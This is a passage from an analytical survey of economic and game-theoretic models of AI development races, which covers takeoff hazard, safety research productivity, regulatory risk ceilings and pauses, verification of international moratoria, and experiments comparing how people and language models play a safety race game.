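Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the speed of progress. The factor $\phi(F)$, the research productivity of the lab's current model, grows tenfold over the takeoff period because more capable models are better at research. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so progress at the end is $10 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 28$ times as fast as at the start. The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

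Safety knowledge grows at the rate

$$\dot S = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since the lab learns from studying the models it has in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety, so that $s$ is 55 percent, it learns 2.16 times as fast. If it puts all its compute into safety, 20 times the usual safety compute, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

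Knowledge then scales down the state and step hazards:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

This is the hazard-scaling form, one of several that fit the same judgments. Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. The hazard rate therefore climbs from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end, which would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month.

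In the model, capability research speeds up as compute grows and AI models improve, but progress in safety research depends only on its share of compute. A 5 percent share therefore produces no more safety progress in the last month than in the first, although it is eight times as much compute. Gan relaxes this assumption in variants of the model, and it matters most for the choice between an early pause and a late one.

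### Fitting the productivity of safety research

The AI Futures Project's example gives no figure for $\sigma$. To get one, Gan treats the capped regime as a 12-month pause at the very start, during which the lab does safety research at its usual 5 percent share and compute stands still. Afterwards the lab develops exactly as it would have done at full speed. The cumulative hazard is then

$$0.00235 \times \frac{1-e^{-12\sigma}}{\sigma} + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511.$$

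The first term is the hazard during the pause, when the lab's weakest model creates a state hazard of 0.235 percent a month. The second is the full-speed hazard, reduced by a year's extra knowledge, and the right side is the hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Solving gives $\sigma = 0.0861$. The pause adds 0.018 to the total hazard, and the extra year of knowledge cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Each month of research at the usual share removes $1 - e^{-0.0861}$, or 8.3 percent, of every later hazard.

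Gan acknowledges that treating the cap as an early pause is a modelling assumption. It doesn't closely match the proposal, because the AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff period and also expects the cap to push companies towards safer designs, closer monitoring and withdrawing models that misbehave. If those measures caused some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, ordinary research would account for less of it, and 8.3 percent would be too high.

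### Whether both promises can hold

The regulator promises a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard rate at every moment, and a deadline, which caps how late any capability level may arrive. The deadline is 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Gan chose this ceiling so that, at the fitted productivity, a lab that slows down just enough to obey it is delayed by exactly 12 months.

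The test asks whether there is enough time to learn what the ceiling requires.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would create a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Knowledge must therefore reach at least $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$, or 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by $0.0861 \times 2.74 = 0.236$ a month, so a halving takes 2.9 months and the whole requirement takes 17.2 months.
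4. The lab has 30 months, the 18 it would have taken at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

If research is less productive than the fit suggests, the 17.2 months increase in inverse proportion to productivity, and they exceed 30 once productivity falls below $17.2/30$, or 0.57 of the fitted value. If a regulator can't rule out productivity that low, no rule can guarantee both the monthly risk limit and the total delay limit. Productivity above that threshold isn't enough to guarantee both limits, because the lab can't develop anything while all its compute is in safety research.

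The same formula shows how the result changes with the cap and the permitted delay. Only the 1.64 percent row with a 12-month delay comes from Gan.

| Cap per company per month | Months of full-time learning | Least productivity, 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay | Most total risk the cap allows in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64% | 17.2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 77% |
| 1% | 19.3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 59% |
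| 0.1% | 29.1 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 9% |

Making the cap ten times as strict requires just under ten more months of learning, because each month removes a constant proportion of the danger. The last column shows that a monthly cap only weakly limits the total risk. A hazard that stayed at the 1.64 percent cap for all 30 months would produce a 77 percent risk, higher than the risk at full speed. The simulated risks are much lower only because the hazard stays far below the cap until the end.

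The result depends heavily on how the lab uses its compute during the hypothetical pause, which the table doesn't show. Suppose that in the year-long pause behind the 40 percent figure, the lab had used the compute freed from capability research for safety. It would have learned 2.16 times as fast, so the same fall in risk would imply that a month at the usual share of compute removes only 3.9 percent of later hazard. If the final hazard is refitted to match and the ceiling stays at 4.92 percent, the lab would need about 29.5 months of full-time learning out of the 30 available.

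### Learning first and developing afterwards

Gan shows that both promises can sometimes hold by constructing a policy that keeps them. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. Then it follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so reproducing the original pace takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the other 87.5 percent can go to safety research or to customers.

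If all of it goes to safety, the policy meets both limits at any productivity above 0.69 of the fitted value. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the final model, developed at full pace, creates step hazard as well as state hazard, and the lab needs one more halving to cover it. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can meet both limits.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the fitted full-speed case. Customers receive no services for 30 months. The paper measures their loss by the services they would have had, with diminishing returns to each month's services. Two versions of the policy reduce this loss by giving customers some compute once development resumes.

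| Policy | Productivity it needs | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost | Risk at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The second version stays under the ceiling only if research is more productive than the fitted value. At the fitted value, the third version has the lowest cost of those that stay under the ceiling. Evidence that research is at least that productive would therefore cut the five-year cost of the guarantee from 13 to 4.1 percent.

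The five-year losses look small because most of the value arrives in the later years, when compute and models are far better. But the model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months throughout, reaching 32 times its starting level after 30 months. A company with no paying customers for two and a half years would have trouble financing that growth, and its investors would need as much confidence in the policy as the regulator has.

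The policy also depends on lessons from weaker models still applying to the strongest one, where the later danger lies. At the fitted productivity, researchers do nearly half their learning on the weakest model. If half of what they know loses its value over the takeoff period, the policy needs more than the fitted productivity and so fails in this scenario. With step hazard included, the productivity it needs is then 2.2 times the theoretical minimum, compared with 1.21 times in the baseline.

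### Early and late pauses

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both expect time to be worth most late in development. In Gan's baseline, the reverse is true. For a lab that pauses at time $t$ and then continues as before, the cumulative hazard saved per month of pause is

$$v(t) = m\,A(t) - w(t),$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $A(t)$ is the hazard still to come and $w(t)$ is the state hazard of the model the lab already has. At the start, $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is tiny, so at the usual safety share a month saves $0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235 = 0.117$. Later the existing model is more dangerous and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The value reaches zero at month 15.9, after which a pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

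This calculation holds research productivity constant. Gan then assumes that the yield of safety research triples over the takeoff period, that half of existing knowledge loses its value, or both. In each case the risk starts at 75 percent, and the lab pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute into safety.

| Yield of research at the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing at the best time |
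|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better research tools alone don't justify waiting, because a lab that waits has no protection against the earlier dangers. Waiting helps only if research improves and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains only about 3 percentage points. Tripling the improvement in research doesn't increase that gain, though a much larger improvement, of the kind Amodei and Bostrom hope AI systems will bring, could. The loss from fading knowledge is far larger than what any choice of date can recover.

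A risk ceiling makes the timing of a pause matter more, since a late pause can't undo a month in which the hazard was already too high. In the last row's scenario, no 12-month pause keeps the hazard under 4.92 percent a month, and an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to do so. With a looser ceiling of 15 percent, a 12-month pause succeeds only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the lab has exceeded the ceiling. A regulator would have to recognise this window of little more than two months while the lab is passing through it.

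### Rules that fix compute instead of risk

The AI Futures Project's other options regulate how companies use their compute without limiting risk directly. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, development under minimum compute shares still finishes on the same date, but the risk is higher. Under a risk ceiling, the lab slows until the risk is acceptable, which takes 25 months of delay instead of 12. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it takes 52 months. Economists call this choice prices versus quantities, and here it determines whether overestimating the productivity of safety research leads to extra risk or extra delay.

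When safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk by keeping the lab longer at each dangerous level. Gan finds that minimum shares tuned to use a year of delay raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. An age limit on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows the lab most near the end. In the same case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. That benefit disappears if moving faster itself makes training more dangerous, which is why the AI Futures Project worries about stockpiled compute.

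He also tested the rules in ten versions of the safety technology, setting full-speed risk at 75 percent in each.

| Rule | Largest fall in risk | Smallest fall, or rise |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 71 points | 15-point fall |
| Pause with the freed compute in safety research | 68 points | 21-point fall |
| Risk ceiling | 74 points | 24-point rise |
| Age limit on research models | 36 points | 12-point rise |

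The rule that the AI Futures Project prefers has both the best and the worst result. Some of the bad results occur because the simulated lab responds to the cap by slowing down late. The model leaves out the possibility that real assessors might instead reward a company for safer designs, so the table is weak evidence against a well-run cap. It is better evidence for moving compute into safety early, which helps in every version.

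Such a shift doesn't require any delay. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan considers taking the compute for extra safety research from customer services while capability research keeps its share, so every capability level arrives on its original date. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have had during the takeoff period, and the lab uses the safety compute early, a 75 percent risk falls to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk falls to 14 percent. For the same loss to customers, also allowing cuts to capability research reduces the lowest achievable risk by less than one percentage point.

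Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much customer services would jump when development finishes, because slowing capability research delays the day its compute becomes available to customers. It is better to take compute from customers now if that jump would be more than 34 percent, and to take some from capability research too if it would be smaller. Taking compute from customers becomes the worse option once capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute. Gan reports that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so his baseline of 50 percent may give the wrong answer for that company.

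### The time institutions need

The analysis so far assumes a regulator that can enforce its rules from the first month. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a crude pause today, but expects a risk cap to require trained assessors and agreed methods. It suggests that companies start with a safety share of 5 percent, small enough that wasting it would do little harm, and raise it to 25 percent once the arrangement works. Its members' median dates for the start of the takeoff period range from 2027 to 2030.

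That is not long by the standards of regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there is still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report. It makes a similar point about a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would matter only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

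Gan's test can include this delay. Suppose the regulator can't act until month $R$ of the takeoff period, and until then the lab develops at full speed with its usual 5 percent safety share. The least productivity that could satisfy both promises becomes

$$\frac{4.05}{0.0861\,\left[R + 2.74\,(30-R)\right]}.$$

It is 0.57 for a regulator that is ready at the start, 0.66 for one that is ready after six months and 0.77 after a year. By month 13.1 the full-speed lab has exceeded the ceiling even at the fitted productivity, and no later action can fulfil the promise. In this model, taking a year to set up the regulator has about the same effect as losing eight months of the 12-month lead.

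Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation now but acquire the means to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should agree on standards in parallel with legislation, with the embedded evaluators checking that they comply.

Rules can also change as evidence comes in. Gan describes a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who study a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting. They derive an adaptive speed limit, which he says gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways the firm might learn. In their model the uncertainty is about how dangerous the technology is, while in Gan's it is about how much safety research helps, and his regulator has to commit to a rule before finding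 out. The difference between the 13 and 4.1 percent losses to customers is a rough upper limit on what early evidence about research productivity could save in his scenario. But someone has to produce that evidence, and a regulator without good assessors will base its changes on bad evidence.

### Verifying a pause while compute grows

An agreement with a rival could provide more time than the lead does. Under the project's larger proposal, the United States and China would pause AI development at roughly the level of top human experts from 2035 until 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tries to work out how long such a pause can hold.

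The follower in his model is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, for example by copying methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. If both sides pause, the gap stays the same but compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly restarts can use more of it. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower breaks the agreement after one year and 5.7 months after two, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

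Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. If the leader has $w$ months to respond, the chance of catching the follower in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for an advance that the other side fails to stop and 1.0 for an open race, and he notes that no evidence guides the underlying values. Cheating doesn't pay if

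$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5, \quad\text{or}\quad mw \ge 0.383.$$

Each country must also prefer the agreement to a race after subtracting the monitoring cost of $27m$, so $27m \le 1.5$ and $m$ can be at most 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a response time of at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
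|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| One month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| Two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

Slow institutions are a problem here too, because each month a government takes to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. In all of these cases, the agreement lasts far less than the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan. Cheaper inspections are the most promising remedy. If they cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin between countries with equal compute.

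Also, the minimum monitoring needed in this game to remove the incentive to cheat at the start of the pause would catch only 32 percent of secret advances in time. Even if both countries spent the most they would accept on monitoring, about half of secret advances would succeed. Reducing that share to a tenth would take more than three times that much monitoring.

The dates depend on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the physical model, a follower that cheats from the start gets ahead for a while, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. With the risks Gan's scenario produces instead of the ones he chose, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable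 only after 6.1 months of shared safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the response time is too short.

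## Adding rivals who fix their safety effort in advance

Without a regulator to limit their speed, developers set their own pace, and a careful developer may lose to a careless one. In the simplest models of this competition, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed and keeps to that decision until somebody wins.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Only the winner builds an AI, which works as intended with probability $s$, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

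The number $\mu$ determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any difference in capability if $\mu$ is 0.1 but rarely changes who wins if $\mu$ is 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. The enmity $e$ runs from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

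They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$. The cost is an extra risk $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the two are equal:

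$$\frac{\varepsilon\,s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad P = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

This holds while $\mu$ is below $en$. Above that, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = c/(1+e(n-1))$. Weak teams give up the most safety, since they would rarely win otherwise and so lose little by taking risks. The probability of disaster is

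$$P = 1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(1+e(n-1))}$$

for $\mu$ up to $1+e(n-1)$.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to cut its own safety to $s-\Delta$, which would give it a payoff of $s-\Delta$, compared with $s(1-e)$ from losing. The leader can therefore raise its safety to $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to challenge it.

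Take two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and suppose that they draw capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk in this race | Average risk over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 67% |

The averages in the last two rows are equal because the higher of two draws averages $2/3$, which gives a safety level of $1/3$, and the gap between the draws also averages $1/3$. Changing one input at a time gives the following average risks.

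| Change to the two-team case | Teams know nothing | Own capability | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability counts twice as much ($\mu = 2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and note that AI developers in 2013 were close to ignorant, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

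In an online discussion titled *AI arms race*, a reader doubted the finding about information because a lab may change its safety effort radically during the race, especially if its leaders come to believe that their current work poses an existential risk. A single fixed choice of $s$ doesn't allow a team to become more careful when it learns that it is close to building something dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms adjust their speed continuously.

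### Giving the race an arrival date

None of these formulas contains a date. The race has no duration, and no safety knowledge builds up while it runs. A modeller who wants risk as a function of the arrival date $T$ has to decide how $n$, $\mu$ and $e$ depend on it. When enmity is 1 and teams know only their own capability, the formula becomes

$$P(T) = 1 - \frac{\mu(T)}{n(T)+1}$$

as long as $\mu$ is no larger than $n$. A later arrival then lowers the risk only if $\mu$ grows by a larger proportion than $n+1$.

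The number of teams could rise or fall. Cheaper chips and published methods let more developers reach the frontier, while the cost of training may force some to quit or merge. The closeness of the race and the weight of capability both affect the risk through $\mu$, since only differences between scores matter. $\mu$ rises if the teams' abilities spread further apart, or if a given difference in ability counts for more relative to skipped precautions. The second could happen if safety testing became so routine that skipping it saved little time. The table starts from three teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and shows how the risk changes under different guesses about a later date.

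| What changes by the later date | Risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Two more teams reach the frontier | 83% |
| The spread of abilities halves | 88% |
| Skipping precautions buys half as much advantage | 50% |
| Two more teams, and skipping buys half as much | 67% |
| Two of the three teams merge | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 63% |

Safety knowledge would seem to favour a later date in any model, but in a race it doesn't have to. Suppose that a team with no precautions causes a disaster with probability $q$ instead of certainty, and that research lowers $q$ over the years. A team with safety $s$ then carries a risk of $q(1-s)$. For teams that know nothing about capabilities, the same derivation gives

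$$P = 1 - \frac{q\mu}{en}$$

while they still take some precautions. A lower $q$ therefore means a higher risk. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the risk is 50 percent at $q = 1$, 60 percent at $q = 0.8$ and 67 percent at $q = 2/3$. By then both teams have dropped all precautions, so the risk equals $q$ and falls from there, but it gets back below 50 percent only when $q$ is below one half.

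This happens because each dropped precaution now adds less risk, so teams keep dropping them until a victory is so likely to end in disaster that it is no longer worth pursuing. The extension is an illustration, not a result that Armstrong and his co-authors published, and it assumes that teams care only about who wins and whether the AI works. But it shows that a modeller can't assume that a curve for the effect of safety knowledge, fitted to a single careful developer, holds in a race.

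### A race that determines its own arrival date

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts several labs into his takeoff model and lets their choices determine when they arrive. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, while safety research always gets 5 percent. Because compute keeps growing, halving the capability research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1.

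A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan's value for $\kappa$ is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if delaying all labs by a month would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

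$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which he sets at one half. For three labs the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the research share for every lab, it would be only 0.25 percent, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves each lab's chance of the prize unchanged.

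| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose $\kappa$ to make three labs reproduce the 18-month takeoff, so the three-lab row is an input. The other rows show how sensitive the result is to the number of labs. He assumes the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in the cases he computed, which have up to five labs.

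Labs in this model also respond to safety progress by speeding up, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research is 25 percent more productive, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. The labs then raise their research share to 61 percent, and the risk rises to 66 percent. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, Gan's labs would raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 percent.

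Restraint by one lab doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three adopts the research share that the common rule sets, its rivals slow from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three.

Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff, but refits the model so that the racing risk is again 75 percent. The gap between racing and a common rule persists in the slower takeoff, but because of the refit, this check can't show whether a slower takeoff is safer. For takeoff periods under about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium.

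### Dividing resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a different model. Their firms divide resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

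They also find that a firm can expect to gain from AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms keep racing even though the expected value of AGI is negative. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

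More resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward, but their effect on risk changes direction at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and speed. In such a market, an earlier arrival could go with a lower risk. A model in which risk depends only on the arrival date would not capture this, since a few rich firms or many poor ones can produce the same date.

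Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Nobody has measured which case applies to the AI industry.

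### Races with a length

The Anh Han and colleagues study races that have a length but no date. In their first model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe development, and strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs. Some developers always play safe and some never do. Others follow a conditional rule, such as starting safe and then copying the opponent, and keep that rule throughout the race even as their actions change.

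In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), the two developers share a benefit $b$ each round in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs $c$, and unsafe development is $s$ times as fast. With $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

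The first developer to finish $W$ steps also wins a final prize $B$. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in $W/s$ rounds, so the prize adds $sB/W$ to its average payoff per round (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020). In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), the race instead continues after each round with probability $\omega$, so it lasts $W = 1/(1-\omega)$ rounds on average.

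As the race gets longer, the prize matters less in each round relative to ordinary earnings. The table shows this for a prize of 100, using the paper's payoff rules and assuming that an unsafe developer loses everything with some probability.

| Steps in the race | Prize per round for a lone unsafe developer | Both do better if both are safe when the chance of loss is above | Unsafe play still pays against an always-safe rival when it is below | Against a rival who copies |
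|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 35% | 66% | 66% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 45% | 62% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 49% | 59% | 51% |

In a five-step race, any chance of loss between 35 and 66 percent creates a dilemma, since both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe alone. In a race of 1,000 steps, the range narrows to 49 to 59 percent, and it almost disappears if the rival copies the other developer's moves. Copying makes no difference in a short race because the first developer to act unsafely wins the prize before retaliation can hurt it much.

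To connect this to an arrival date, a modeller has to say how long a step takes. If a step takes six months, moving arrival from two and a half years away to ten years away lengthens the race from 5 steps to 20, which barely changes the temptation. The prize dominates until around 60 steps, or 30 years. Longer races help more if the prize is smaller or if developers make decisions more often. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, and including it would make mutual safety worth having at a lower chance of loss.

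### People and language models in the same race

Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this race for money. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then ran it with language models. The payoffs per round are as above, and the prize is 100. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends after each round with probability 0.2, for an average of nine rounds.

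The player who is ahead at the end wins the prize but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the condition. A player who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback.

An evolutionary version of the game predicts unsafe moves 99 percent of the time at the 10 percent level, 98 percent at 60 and 2 percent at 90. People didn't show this sharp switch. In their preregistered comparison, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60 and 90 percent levels. Their exploratory analysis linked unsafe moves to being behind and to facing an opponent who had just played unsafe.

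Pham's group compared 340 human players with 60 runs from each of seven models. The table gives the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. A clustering program sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Pham and colleagues also found that a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks moved the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. For people, a test of risk tolerance before the game predicted almost nothing.

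The models' moves may not reflect an understanding of the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Races with more players did not clearly support the idea that competition increases recklessness. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs and the prompt also change with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test of the theory.

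Neither experiment varied the expected length of the race, so they can't show whether people or models play more safely in longer races. The rules of the game give some reason to think they might not. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, that move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. In an 18-round race, the chance of a setback is only 5 percent, because it depends on the proportion of unsafe moves and not on their number.

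### Two countries and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused never does. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is now the winner's advantage. A catastrophe causes each country a loss of $C$. Unlike in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, $C$ can be larger than the value of winning.

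If both countries make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$. The table applies their formulas with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, so racing alone multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

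| Lead $\Delta$ | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Two countries that are level in the race can sustain a pause once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but only if each trusts the other to pause too. Without that trust, they would pause only if a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad as winning is good. If one country has a clear lead, they don't need trust even when a catastrophe would be much less bad than that, but in some cases the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it.

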